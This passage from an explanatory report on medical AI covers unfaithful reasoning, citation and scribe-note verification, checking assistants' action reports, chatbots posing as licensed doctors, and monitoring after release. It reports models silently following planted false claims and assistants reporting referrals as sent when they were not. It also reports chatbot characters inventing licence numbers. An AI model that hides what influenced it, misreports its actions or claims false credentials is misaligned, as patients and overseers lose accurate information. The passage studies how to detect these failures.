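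On a subset of 1,153 questions, the researchers checked whether the models mentioned the claims they had been given. The two open models did so in 81–98% of their hidden reasoning. The visible answers mentioned the claims much less often. GPT-5.4's answers left out the bare assertion 87% of the time, and 61% of those answers had followed it. When its answers left out a false clinical claim, only 2% had followed it. A clinician who sees no mention of a doubtful claim therefore can't tell whether the model ignored it or relied on it.

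Access to the hidden reasoning would help detect misled answers. A weaker model that read one open model's reasoning caught 46% of them and wrongly flagged 5% of the other answers. It caught 78% when given a description of what to look for, but the researchers had written that description using the same data. The best result using only visible answers was 32%. The makers of leading commercial models usually withhold the full reasoning, so a hospital that wants this check would have to negotiate for access or use an open model.

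*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a model's stated reasoning can be faithful even if it doesn't mention a hint that influenced the answer. For example, a colleague's remark might make a doctor think of lupus, and the doctor might then find a rash and joint pain that support that diagnosis. Notes that cite only the rash and joint pain would leave out the remark but still give the doctor's real reasons.

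To check whether this happens, Linzmayer and Elhadad took reasoning that had silently led to the planted answer, cut it off partway, and pasted it under the same question without the misleading text. If the model still reached the planted answer, the written steps must have carried the influence. The planted answer typically became more likely than not about a third of the way through the reasoning after false clinical claims, but only about 70% of the way through after bare assertions. So the written steps seem to carry much of the influence of a false claim, whereas an assertion may leave little trace in them until the model is about to answer. The experiment covered 40 pieces of reasoning from one small model and had no comparison with normal reasoning, in which a model may also settle on its answer late.

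### Whether explanations help clinicians catch errors

Even a faithful explanation protects patients only if clinicians can use it to spot bad advice. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* with 457 US hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Each read descriptions of real patients with respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. After two cases without AI, they saw three with advice from a standard model and three with advice from a deliberately biased one. Half the participants, chosen at random, also saw heat maps meant to explain the advice.

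Malcom and Smith, in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, describe a model that predicted pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Its heat maps highlighted signs of low bone density, which is unrelated to pneumonia, so an attentive clinician had a fair chance of noticing the problem.

The table gives the change in accuracy from a baseline of 73%, in percentage points.

| Advice | Without heat maps | With heat maps |
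|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Heat maps reduced the harm from the biased model by about 2 points, but the improvement was not statistically significant, and its 95% interval ran from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. Jabbour and colleagues conclude that explanations did not mitigate the harm, which is slightly too strong, because an improvement at the upper end of that interval would undo more than half of the harm. A hospital still could not rely on heat maps like these to protect against a biased model.

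A smaller study found equally little benefit from explanations. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes 35 neurosurgeons who read brain MRIs with 82.5% accuracy without AI, 87.7% with AI predictions, and 88.5% when they also saw heat maps explaining the predictions. The gain from the heat maps was not statistically significant.

Studies that favour explanations often don't test them with incorrect AI advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only correct advice. An explanation that only made clinicians more trusting would have raised accuracy in that study but lowered it with Jabbour's biased model. Better evidence comes from *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension*, a study of radiology reports. When both the reader and the AI were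 wrong, the AI's explanation moved readers towards the right answer. These readers were not clinicians, but the result suggests that some explanations can help people notice an error.

Critics also worry about false reassurance. Babic and colleagues, quoted in HealthExec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*, use the term "ersatz understanding" for the feeling of insight people get from after-the-fact explanations. Something similar may have happened in Afolabi and colleagues' study, where ten laypeople gave similar ratings to three models' answers to patients' questions, while five physicians saw clear differences in quality.

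### What an explanation can still do

An explanation can be useful even if it isn't faithful to how the model reached its answer. Suppose a dosing tool recommends a full dose of an antibiotic and gives normal kidney function as a reason, but that morning's blood test shows kidney failure. The doctor can check the reason in seconds and reject the advice, whether or not kidney function influenced the model. However, even if every fact in an explanation is true, the advice can still be wrong. Heat maps rarely contain facts a doctor can check this way, which might partly explain their poor results.

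The two sides also agree on more than their titles suggest. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, Ghassemi said in a talk that explanations can and should help people audit and monitor systems for flaws and biases. Jia and colleagues mostly use them this way. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* suggests one such audit, which compares the inputs that contributed most to a model's right predictions with those that contributed most to its wrong ones. An auditor has time to examine hundreds of cases and test any suspicion with further experiments, while a doctor on a ward has only a few seconds to consider one patient. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) also responds to the critics, but a theoretical argument can't establish whether explanations help that doctor.

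An experiment could test whether explanations help clinicians tell right advice from wrong. Researchers would randomly give clinicians AI advice with its real explanations, with explanations shuffled between cases, or with none, and make some of the advice wrong. They would then count how much wrong advice each group rejected and how much right advice it accepted. If shuffled explanations worked as well as real ones, the content of the explanations would not be helping clinicians judge the advice. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* tried a version of this by scrambling the reasons given for insulin doses without telling the clinicians, but in only ten cases.

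Testing the claim about developers requires a different experiment. Researchers could build models with known shortcuts, such as the priest's visit, and ask teams of engineers and clinicians to judge whether each model was safe to use. Some teams would get explanation tools, and others would get equal time and money to collect more validation data. If the teams with explanation tools found more of the shortcuts, developers would have good reason to include audits with these tools in their safety cases. If they found no more, the money would be better spent on testing the model in another hospital.

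## Checking what a system says about its sources, actions and credentials

Claims about sources, actions and licences concern things outside the model, so a hospital can usually check them against a separate record. Anyone can look up a trial that an answer cites, for example, although a hospital can't easily find out why the model gave that answer. A hospital can also check a clinical note against a recording of the visit, if there is one.

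| Claim by the system | Outside record | What software can check alone |
|---|---|---|
| "This trial supports the dose" | Indexes of papers and retractions, and the paper itself | Whether the paper exists and whether a journal has retracted it; with some errors, whether it supports the claim |
| "The patient's throat was red" | The recording of the visit, or the patient's chart | Many false statements, but few omissions |
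| "The referral has been sent" | The software's log and the receiving clinic's system | Almost everything, if the two systems are connected |
| "I am licensed in Pennsylvania" | The licensing board's register | Whether the licence number is valid and who holds it |

### Citations

*When fluency outpaces provenance* separates three questions about a citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the user's purpose. Software can answer the first by looking up the paper's identifier in an index such as PubMed and comparing the title and authors with those in the citation. The comparison is needed because a model can attach a real identifier to the wrong paper.

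Real papers that don't fully support the claim they are cited for are now a bigger problem than invented papers. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), which gave AI research agents unsolved biomedical questions, found that nearly all the papers they cited existed, although one model, GLM-5.1, made up some trial registration numbers. For DeepSeek-V4, the best of three models, a language model acting as judge rated 41% of the real citations as supporting the claim, 46% as partly supporting it and 13% as the wrong paper. A second judge rated 8% as the wrong paper. Both judges read only titles and abstracts, so they probably marked down some papers that support the claim in the full text.

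SourceCheckup, an automated audit published in 2025, did the same for the web sources that models cite when they answer medical questions. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) reports that, in this audit, the cited sources did not fully support 50–90% of the responses from seven models. Even when GPT-4o could search the web, about 30% of its individual statements lacked support. If 30% of statements lack support and the errors are independent, an answer with five statements has only a 17% chance of being fully supported.

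Those models are now old. The more recent *Comparison of ChatGPT-Generated Patient Information on Testicular Cancer Across Two Assessment Periods* (Ekenci and Altan, 2026) put the same 61 questions to ChatGPT in December 2024 and August 2026, and asked for references after each answer. Two urologists rated 77% of the sources as high quality in 2024 and 97% in 2026. The share that fully supported the claim rose less, from 80% to 86%, and that rise could be due to chance. Because ChatGPT gave the references only after answering, they show that it can find a matching source, not that it based its answer on one.

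Even when a model retrieves documents first, it can cite a passage that was not the source of its statement. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* cites work by van Dort and Heuss, who looked inside such a model and found that whether it attached a citation was separable from whether the statement came from the cited passage. A citation is therefore weak evidence that the model used the source.

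### Making the model quote its source

A citation to a 100-page guideline leaves the doctor to find the relevant sentence. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, tested a stricter arrangement, in which a model has to attach an exact quotation to every clinical claim. They gave 14 models 222 invented questions along with relevant sections of four American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes, and checked the answers in four steps:

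1. Software splits the answer into sentences, and a language model picks out those that make a checkable claim.
2. Software confirms that each claim has a citation.
3. Software searches the cited section for the quotation, allowing for small differences in formatting and for cuts marked with an ellipsis.
4. A language model that sees only the question, the claim and the quotation judges whether the quotation supports all of the claim, part of it or none of it, or contradicts it.

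The table shows the results for three of the models, as shares of all their claims. For the last column, the researchers looked for a better quotation in the sections that the model had read.

| Model | Has a genuine quotation | Quotation supports the whole claim | Same, after a search for better quotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98% | 76% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98% | 37% | 85% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 57% | 25% | 39% |

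The 37% figure for Claude Opus 5 measures how easily a reader can verify the answer, not how often the answer is wrong. Suppose a model writes that a patient with diabetes should start a statin and have a cholesterol test within 12 weeks, but quotes only a sentence about the statin. The advice about the test may be correct, and may appear in the next paragraph of the guideline, but the reader can't tell from the quotation. A product could run the search for better quotations before showing the answer, and mark any claim it still couldn't support. The answers were relatively easy to support because the researchers had generated the questions from the guidelines, but real questions often go beyond what any guideline covers.

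### Whether the source is current and sound

A source can exist and support the claim but still be worthless because the journal has retracted it. Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, tested nine free AI tools on 15 retracted papers between June and September 2025. They asked each tool for an overview of the topic, relevant articles and a summary of the paper, and asked whether a journal had retracted the paper and why.

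ChatGPT 5 did best, with all five answers correct for 8 of the 15 retracted papers. Three research tools (SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus) did not get all five right for any paper. SciSpace included 8 of the 15 in its overviews without a warning. Newer versions may do better, but fixing this failure hardly requires a better model. The researchers took the papers from Retraction Watch, a public database of retractions, so an automatic lookup there would have flagged all 15.

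Software can also check whether a cited guideline is the latest edition. A clinician still has to decide whether a trial is good enough, or whether its patients resemble the one being treated. Good sources don't guarantee a good answer. In August 2026, nearly all of ChatGPT's sources on testicular cancer were of high quality, but 4 of its 61 answers were misleading. One described the role of radiotherapy more broadly than current guidelines do.

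### Checking a note one statement at a time

A clinical note can mix true and false statements, so a checker has to assess each one separately. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) automates this for summaries of hospital stays. A language model splits both the summary and the patient's chart into simple statements. For each statement in the summary, the system retrieves up to 50 of the most relevant statements from the chart. The model then decides whether these support the summary's statement, fail to support it, or do not address it, and gives a reason. In one case, a summary attributed a patient's breathing tube to worsening septic shock, but according to nursing notes that VeriFact cited, staff had inserted it for a procedure.

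Splitting a sentence into separate statements can introduce errors. Given a sentence that listed several tests and the conditions they had ruled out, the model wrote that a heart ultrasound showed no infection around the eyes, which a heart ultrasound cannot detect.

To test VeriFact, 25 clinicians spent 1,618 hours labelling 13,290 statements about 100 patients. On summaries written by a language model, VeriFact agreed with the clinicians' consensus on 92.7% of whole sentences and 88.8% of the shorter statements. The paper suggests that this beats the average clinician, because the highest agreement between clinicians was 88.5%. That comparison is too generous to VeriFact because the 88.5% is for the shorter statements, where VeriFact was about level. The figure also measures agreement between clinicians, and a clinician will usually agree with a consensus more often than with a single colleague.

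As with the model graders described earlier, high overall agreement can hide missed errors. Among the shorter statements that at least one clinician considered unsupported, the clinicians agreed with each other only 34% of the time. The answer key is therefore least reliable for statements that may be unsupported, which matter most. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best agreement on a test of this kind had reached 93.2% by 2026.

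### An invented example

AI scribes listen to a visit and draft the note, so the best record to check them against is the recording. In this invented example, a woman phones her doctor about a sore throat that began three days ago. She mentions that penicillin once gave her a rash. The doctor explains that examining her throat is impossible by phone, asks her to come in tomorrow for a swab, and prescribes the antibiotic clarithromycin. The scribe drafts this note:

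> Sore throat for three days. On examination, throat red with enlarged tonsils. Swab taken. Prescribed clarithromycin.

| Statement | What the recording contains | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The sore throat has lasted three days | The patient says so | Supported |
| The throat was red | The doctor says an examination is impossible by phone | Contradicted |
| The tonsils were enlarged | The same remark | Contradicted |
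| Someone took a swab | The doctor asks the patient to come in for one tomorrow | Contradicted |
| The doctor prescribed clarithromycin | The doctor says so | Supported |

The check catches the reported examination that never happened, but a hospital could catch that error more easily with a rule that flags any examination findings in the note of a phone call. The false claim about the swab could also do harm, because staff who believe a sample is already at the laboratory won't ask the patient for one. The check misses the omitted penicillin reaction, which may be the most dangerous error, because the note contains no statement about it.

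### Errors in real scribes' notes

Fox and colleagues ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes, which produced 565 notes. Most of the consultations were recordings or transcripts from existing research collections, and the researchers wrote 40 themselves. A language model searched each note twelve times for errors, and two models then tried to refute every important candidate error. At least one error remained after this check in 31% of the notes (95% interval 27% to 36%).

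Two of the three products recorded examinations that could not have happened. In one phone consultation, the clinician said they could not examine the patient as they normally would at this point, yet the note has a physical examination section describing the rash. In another consultation, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible, but the note listed an aspirin allergy. The patient had chest pain, so the false entry could have led staff to withhold aspirin during a heart attack.

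The scribes had no access to a patient record, which would normally supply details such as the patient's name and sex. Excluding invented identities and dates, the share of notes with an error falls to 25%.

Clinicians who checked samples of the surviving errors upheld 32 of 33. They also judged all 13 of the rejected candidates they saw in the same sittings to be real errors, which suggests the standard was strict. In a sample of the notes, the share with an error ranged from 28% to 97% depending on the standard the reviewing models applied. As with the advertised hallucination rates discussed earlier, a buyer can't interpret a scribe's error rate without knowing what counted as an error.

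### Finding what a note leaves out

Omissions are common in AI-drafted notes. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a pilot in which 31 physicians used a scribe for two months in 2024 and rated 356 of the resulting notes. Fox and colleagues report that 18% of those notes had an accidental omission, close to the 15% in their own findings.

The usual automatic check is to give a language model the transcript and the note and ask it to find problems. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested eight versions of this check on pairs of notes that differed by one error. The checkers gave the flawed note the lower score in 79–94% of pairs when the error was something added or altered, but in only 50–63% when it was an omission. Guessing would give 50%. Rewording the instructions did not help much. The researchers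 attribute the difference to omissions leaving no text for the model to examine.

Reversing the check helps find omissions. A model lists the facts in the transcript, then looks for each one in the note. In the invented example, "penicillin gave her a rash" would be on the list, and the model would not find it in the note. The most sensitive version of this method flagged 37% of the notes with an omission and 6% of the complete ones. If those rates held in a clinic where 15% of notes have an omission, the check would flag about 107 of every 1,000 notes, and about half of those would have an omission. It would still miss nearly two-thirds of the notes with an omission. The rates may well differ in practice, since the researchers had to reset the cut-off when they moved from their test notes to those of real products.

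Physicians may be better than software at noticing omissions. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment with planted errors in which physicians caught omissions about as often as other factual mistakes. A hospital could therefore let software check what a note contains and ask the clinician to focus on what is missing, starting with allergies and medication, which made up the largest group of errors in the study of three scribes.

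### Reports of actions

An assistant that can use other software may write "the referral has been sent" when no clinic has received one. Checking this takes four steps:

1. Turn the sentence into details to look up, such as the patient, the clinic and the time.
2. Search the log for the command and the reply to it. The software that carries out the model's commands should write this log, because a log written by the model is just another claim by the system.
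3. Search the receiving clinic's system for the referral, and compare the patient, the reason and the urgency.
4. Go through the rest of the log for actions that the assistant took and did not report, such as cancelling an existing appointment.

The two records together also show what went wrong.

| Log | Receiving clinic | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No command | No referral | The assistant reported something it never tried |
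| Command and an error message | No referral | The assistant tried, failed and left out the failure |
| Command and a confirmation | No referral | The referral got lost between the two systems |
| Command and a confirmation | Referral for the wrong patient | The assistant or the software mixed up two patients |

A better model might fix the first two problems but would do nothing about the third.

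Evaluators can make some tasks impossible and measure how often an assistant still reports success. Suppose they give an assistant 200 referrals to send and take the receiving clinic's system offline for 40 of them. If the assistant reports success for 10 of those 40, it misreports a quarter of its failures. At that rate, in a hospital where 2% of referrals fail this way, about 5 in every 1,000 referred patients would be waiting for an appointment that nobody is arranging. A benchmark such as PhysicianBench checks the patient's record after each run, which shows whether the assistant completed the task. Evaluators would also have to compare the record with what the assistant said it did to detect false reports.

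The study of AI scribes provides some related evidence, although scribes only describe what clinicians do. All three products sometimes recorded a planned test as already done. In one case, the patient still had to arrange a heart tracing with reception, but the note recorded it as performed in the clinic that day. In one consultation, two of the products recorded a thumb splint as fitted, although the clinician had changed their mind and chosen a wrist brace.

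Makers can avoid much of the problem by having ordinary code, rather than the model, report success. For example, the code can display "referral received" with a reference number once the receiving system has returned one. If no number arrives, the screen shows that the referral is still pending, whatever the model has written.

### Claims to hold a licence

Checking a claimed licence takes one search of a public register. Pennsylvania did this before it sued Character Technologies, whose website, Character.AI, lets people create and talk to chatbot characters. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), filed on 1 May, describes how a state investigator opened a free account, searched for "psychiatry" and chose a character called Emilie. The site described the character as "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." Users had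 interacted with Emilie about 45,500 times by mid-April.

The investigator wrote that he felt sad, empty and tired. The chatbot mentioned depression and offered to book an assessment. When he asked whether it could assess if medication might help, it replied, "Well technically, I could. It's within my remit as a Doctor." It claimed to have a medical degree from Imperial College London and full UK registration. It then said it was also licensed in Pennsylvania and gave the number PS306189, which is not a valid medical licence number in the state.

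Pennsylvania's case is based on its Medical Practice Act, which forbids practising medicine, or offering to, without a licence. The state argues that the company itself breaks this law by letting a character present itself to the public as a licensed doctor. The state can ask the court to order a stop to the practice without showing that anyone was harmed.

That makes the facts easy to establish, since the state needs little more than one conversation and one search of the register. The legal question is harder, because a company in this position could argue that visitors to a role-playing site know the characters are fictional, and that an actor who plays a doctor is not practising medicine. But actors don't usually offer to assess an audience member who describes symptoms of depression. Giving a licence number in reply to a direct question also goes well beyond playing a part, because its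 only purpose is to persuade someone that the licence is real.

Other sites have the same problem. *As Pennsylvania Cracks Down on AI, Multiple Chatbots Continue to Pose as Doctors* (White, 2026) reports that Spotlight PA, a news organisation, repeated the state's test on ten popular companion and role-playing chatbots. Characters on five sites (Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI) gave false Pennsylvania licence numbers. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did not claim to be licensed under the same circumstances.

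The test shows that these products will make the claim when prompted, but not how often ordinary users come across it. On some sites, the reporter had to create the doctor first. A Replika character first said it couldn't give advice and recommended a healthcare provider. After the reporter told the character it was a doctor, it gave a licence number when asked. Talkie, by contrast, had a ready-made "Dr. Jenna" with more than 37,000 "connectors".

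The Replika conversation also shows the limits of disclaimers. A user who reads at the start that a chatbot can't give medical advice may still believe a licence number it gives ten minutes later. Evaluators who count disclaimers should therefore test whole conversations, including ones in which the user tells the chatbot to act as a doctor.

Companies could do most of this checking automatically. Character.AI has more than 18 million characters, which is too many for people to review. But software can put the same questions to every character whose description mentions medicine and search the replies for claims to hold a licence. This doesn't require a register, because medical boards license people, so any such claim by a chatbot is false. The register is still useful for checking whether an invented licence number belongs to a real doctor, because a worried patient might look up the number,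 find the doctor's name and trust it.

Some states have gone further and restricted the service itself. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. A regulator enforcing such a ban doesn't have to prove that a chatbot misstated its credentials. But the ban also covers chatbots that disclose they are software, including any that help people.

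### When the record is wrong

All these checks depend on the outside record being right. A recording of a visit captures only what people said, which may be wrong. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested two scribes on simulated visits in which an interpreter made 20 errors. The first scribe carried 11 of them into the note and the second carried 12. Of the 10 errors that affected the patient's words, the first carried over 8 and the second carried over all 10. A checker that relied on the interpreter's version would mark those statements as supported, but one that understood both languages could compare that version with what the patient said.

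Charts are less reliable. Chung and colleagues point out that VeriFact treats everything in the chart as true, although charts contain misdiagnoses and outdated text copied forward. An error can also remain in old notes after a clinician has corrected it in a newer one. If a new patient's records have not arrived, VeriFact will mark many true statements as not addressed.

Notes written by clinicians are no more reliable as a reference standard. When Fox and colleagues had a language model compare 98 clinician-written notes from two research collections with the transcripts, it found at least one material discrepancy in every note, and an average of 7 to 11 per note. Some of these may be details that a sensible clinician would leave out, but a scribe that reproduced such a note exactly would also reproduce its errors.

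AI scribes can make this worse, because their notes become part of the chart. Once a clinician signs a note describing an examination that never happened, a later AI summary can repeat the error and still pass a check against the chart. Only the recording of the visit could reveal the mistake. Hospitals have good privacy reasons to delete recordings soon after a visit, but keeping a random sample longer, with the patients' consent, would let them measure how often false statements enter their charts.

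## Can monitoring after release replace evidence before it?

A hospital that checks an AI scribe's notes against recordings finds errors only after the product is in use. Regulators have usually wanted the main evidence before release. In its August 2026 discussion paper, quoted by Innolitics, the FDA asks whether it should make an exception for generative AI and "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks in return for more monitoring after release.

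Lenz points to older FDA guidance under which later data could already justify authorising a device whose effectiveness was still in question. In Lenz's experience, the agency has been reluctant to do this. Lenz also thinks the monitoring ideas in the new paper may require new legal powers.

### The argument for earlier release

Innolitics strongly supports replacing premarket evidence with monitoring after release. It argues that a premarket study tests one version of a product on one group of patients, months before launch, and that the maker has to pay for the study before earning anything. Some companies go bankrupt before then. Monitoring tests whatever version is on sale, on the patients who use it, for as long as they use it. Innolitics' clients would benefit from a cheaper route to market, but its points about versions and patients are sound.

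Monitoring can also find failures too rare for a study to detect reliably. Suppose a chatbot that advises people with chest pain gives a dangerous answer to one user in 50,000. A study of 5,000 people would have about a 10% chance of including a dangerous answer, and by the rule of three, finding none would be compatible with a rate 30 times as high. If a million people used the chatbot in a year, about 20 would get a dangerous answer.

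In its comment of 19 October 2026, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce warned that a badly calibrated framework could delay patients' access to useful tools. It wants both the evidence required and the controls after release to increase gradually with a product's risk.

### The argument against

Patients who use a product early bear the risk that it doesn't work, and unlike trial participants, they may not know they are taking it. In 2025, the FDA requested comment on how to measure AI devices in use. The National Health Council, whose members include the leading US patient organisations, replied that AI rules must prioritise patient safety and consistent performance. MedTech Dive reports that patients who responded wanted stronger reporting after release, while medical groups wanted manufacturers to do the reporting.

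Device companies opposed new universal monitoring requirements and considered the existing quality rules sufficient, according to RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*. AdvaMed, their main lobby group, had already taken a similar position on generative AI (Al-Faruque, 2025, *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*). The American College of Radiology disagreed and wanted the FDA to update its pathways. If makers got lighter requirements before release and no stronger duties afterwards, patients would bear extra risk and get nothing in return.

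The August 2026 paper drew hundreds more comments, some of which don't clearly take a side. The American Medical Association's *AMA outlines path forward for FDA oversight of genAI in medicine* calls for risk-based oversight that protects patients while supporting responsible innovation. Both supporters and opponents of trading evidence before release for monitoring after it could accept that position.

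Opponents can also point to products that stayed in use long after poor results came out, such as the original Epic Sepsis Model and computer-aided detection for mammograms. Supporters can reply that nobody had agreed in advance when to stop using either product.

A rough calculation shows how much depends on the speed of withdrawal. On average, early release does more good than harm if:

chance it works × monthly benefit × months gained > chance it harms × monthly harm × months until withdrawal

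Suppose a trial would take 24 months, and an effective product does as much good each month as a harmful one does damage. If a harmful product would be withdrawn within six months, early release is worthwhile as long as the product has more than a 20% chance of working. If withdrawal would take seven years, the chance has to be above 78%. The calculation leaves out products that do neither good nor harm and only waste money.

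### How monitoring works

The FDA's paper lists three methods. In the simplest, the maker reruns the benchmark that the product passed before release and applies the same pass marks. Suppose a product got 900 of 1,000 cases right before release and now gets 880. Chance could explain that difference between two separate sets of cases, but these are the same cases, so the maker can count how many results changed. If the product now fails 40 cases that it used to pass and passes 20 that it used to fail:

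z = (40 − 20) / √(40 + 20) = 2.6

A value this far from zero would occur about 1% of the time if nothing had changed. A language model's answers vary between runs, but random changes should go in both directions about equally often. Clinicians can also read the 40 new failures, which might all involve the same drug.

A fixed benchmark can detect changes in the product but not in its users. In 2024, Innolitics proposed using an AI model to write new test cases that resemble each hospital's patients and comparing them nightly with the device's answers. This would help if the test cases do resemble those patients.

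Independent clinicians can also review a sample of real inputs and outputs, which may include questions that no benchmark covers. If they read 200 conversations a month and one in 1,000 contains a serious error, they have an 18% chance of reading at least one in a given month and a 91% chance over a year. The FDA asks whether "machine-based supervisory agents" could do some of the monitoring. Software could read every conversation, but someone would first have to measure how many serious errors it misses.

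The last method is to watch for drift, a change in patients, practice or software that alters how well a model performs. The maker compares current inputs with those in the original test, often using a measure called the population stability index:

index = sum over all groups of (share now − share in test) × ln(share now / share in test)

Suppose the share of patients under 60 has fallen from 50% to 35%, the share aged 60 to 79 has stayed at 30%, and the share aged 80 or over has risen from 20% to 35%. The population stability index is then 0.14. By convention, a value below 0.1 means little change and one above 0.25 means a large change, so this result calls for a closer look.

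Monitoring can detect a change in inputs within days, because it doesn't have to wait for diagnoses. But such a change is only indirect evidence of a problem. The product may still work well if its patients are older than before, and it may start giving bad advice to the same kinds of patients because treatment guidelines have changed.

Regulators have not settled how to combine these methods. Covington's *FDA Requests Public Comment on Real-World Evaluation of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) reports that the FDA was still asking which indicators best measure safety and how to divide the work between people and software. The Consumer Technology Association (CTA) has complained that generative AI tools have no standard protocols for proving clinical accuracy. A regulator that relies on monitoring would need to choose the measures before release, or the maker could choose flattering ones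 later.

### How long it takes to notice a decline

Suppose a tool catches 90% of patients with a condition, and then something reduces its sensitivity to 80%. The number of confirmed cases needed to detect the fall with a single one-sided test is about:

n = ((1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁))²

where p₀ is the old sensitivity and p₁ the new one. The figure 1.645 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and 0.842 sets the chance of detecting a real fall (the test's power) at 80%. The table assumes that a hospital confirms 20 cases a month.

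| Fall in sensitivity | Confirmed cases needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% to 70% | 20 | 1 month |
| 90% to 80% | 69 | 3 to 4 months |
| 90% to 85% | 253 | About 13 months |

Over those 69 cases, the tool would miss about 14 patients instead of 7. Even then, the hospital would have a one-in-five chance of not detecting the drop in sensitivity.

To measure the tool's sensitivity, a hospital must include confirmed cases that the tool missed, and finding them takes extra work. If the hospital investigates only flagged patients, every case it confirms is one the tool caught, so the measured sensitivity will always be 100%.

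Testing every month would raise more false alarms. Over a year, twelve separate tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, have a 46% chance of producing at least one. A running score called a CUSUM is better suited to repeated checks. In this example, each missed case adds 0.69 to the score, each caught case subtracts 0.12, and the score never goes below zero. At 90% sensitivity the score tends to fall, while at 80% it tends to rise until it crosses an alarm level. The hospital sets that level according to how many false alarms it will tolerate.

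Ten such hospitals pooling their data would collect 69 cases faster, in about ten days if they could confirm them that quickly. By then, the tool would still have missed about seven extra patients. Each further month taken to fix or withdraw it would add about two missed patients per hospital, or 20 across ten hospitals and 1,000 across 500. This is a strong reason to release a lightly tested product to a few hospitals first.

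### When a good alert looks false

Outcomes become harder to interpret once staff act on a tool's advice. If an alert leads to treatment that prevents the predicted event, the alert looks like a false alarm in the records.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients would deteriorate without extra treatment. A tool flags 80 of them, along with 120 patients who would have been fine.

| | Treatment has no effect | Treatment prevents half | Treatment prevents 90% |
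|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 80 | 40 | 8 |
| Unflagged patients who deteriorate | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Apparent sensitivity | 80% | 67% | 29% |
| Apparent positive predictive value | 40% | 20% | 4% |

The tool is equally good in all three columns, but it looks worse the more its alerts help patients. A hospital that relied on these figures might switch off a tool that was saving lives. A maker that retrained the model on these records would teach it that patients with clear warning signs usually do well.

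The error can also be in the opposite direction. In the study of the revised Epic model, for example, an alert could help a patient meet the definition of sepsis.

Reviewers can reduce the problem by judging each alert without knowing what happened next. A comparison group without alerts would be more reliable. Withholding an alert known to help would be unethical, but the FDA's proposal concerns products whose benefit is still uncertain. A regulator could therefore require makers to release such products to hospitals in random order, so that the hospitals still waiting provide the comparison.

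### Recalls and reports of harm

The current system for detecting harm depends heavily on people noticing and reporting it. Makers and hospitals must tell the FDA about deaths and serious injuries that a device may have contributed to, and the agency publishes the reports in a database. Handley and colleagues analysed reports on AI devices in 2024 and found that many lacked enough information to tell whether the AI had contributed to the event.

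Many harms never reach the FDA's database. If a chatbot wrongly reassures someone with chest pain, that person may have a heart attack at home, and the family may not know about the conversation. If the chatbot gave 20 dangerous answers a year and people reported one in ten, the FDA would receive two reports a year.

A report also does not prove what caused a problem. In 2026, a Reuters investigation of an AI-assisted surgical navigation device found that reports of malfunctions and injuries had increased after the maker added AI. The maker disputed that the device had caused the injuries. The AI may have misled surgeons, but reports could also have increased because more surgeons were using the device or because staff had become more willing to report problems. To distinguish between these explanations, investigators would need the number of operations before and after the change, and logs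 of what the device displayed during each operation.

Recalls are firmer evidence of a fault, because someone has concluded that the product needs correcting. But a recall doesn't prove that the product hurt anyone, and the correction may be a simple software update. A 2025 study in *JAMA Health Forum* found that recalls of AI devices were concentrated soon after clearance and mostly affected products with no reported clinical validation.

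A fault that appears within months of release was probably there at release, and a better premarket test might have found it. The early recalls could therefore reflect inadequate premarket testing, though supporters of relying on monitoring instead could take them as a sign that problems come to light quickly. The link between recalls and missing validation also suggests that testing was inadequate, but firms that skip validation may be careless in other respects too.

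### Change plans approved in advance

Monitoring is more useful if a maker can fix problems quickly. Under a predetermined change control plan, the FDA approves certain future changes when it authorises the device. The plan describes each change, how the maker will test it and what results the new version must achieve. If a version meets these conditions, the maker can release it without a new application. Innolitics told the FDA's advisers that such plans are like test-driven development, in which programmers write a test before the code, "but you're getting your tests pre-approved". According to Covington, the first plans appeared as early as 2020, several years before Congress authorised them.

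Comparing each new version with the one the FDA originally authorised prevents small declines from adding up. If a plan instead lets each version score up to one point below the previous one, ten updates could lower the score by ten points even though every one passed.

Lenz also points out that the existing quality rules require new verification after a design change, but a generative product's performance may drift even when its design stays the same. A plan could close this gap by requiring tests on fixed dates as well as after changes.

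### When the foundation model changes

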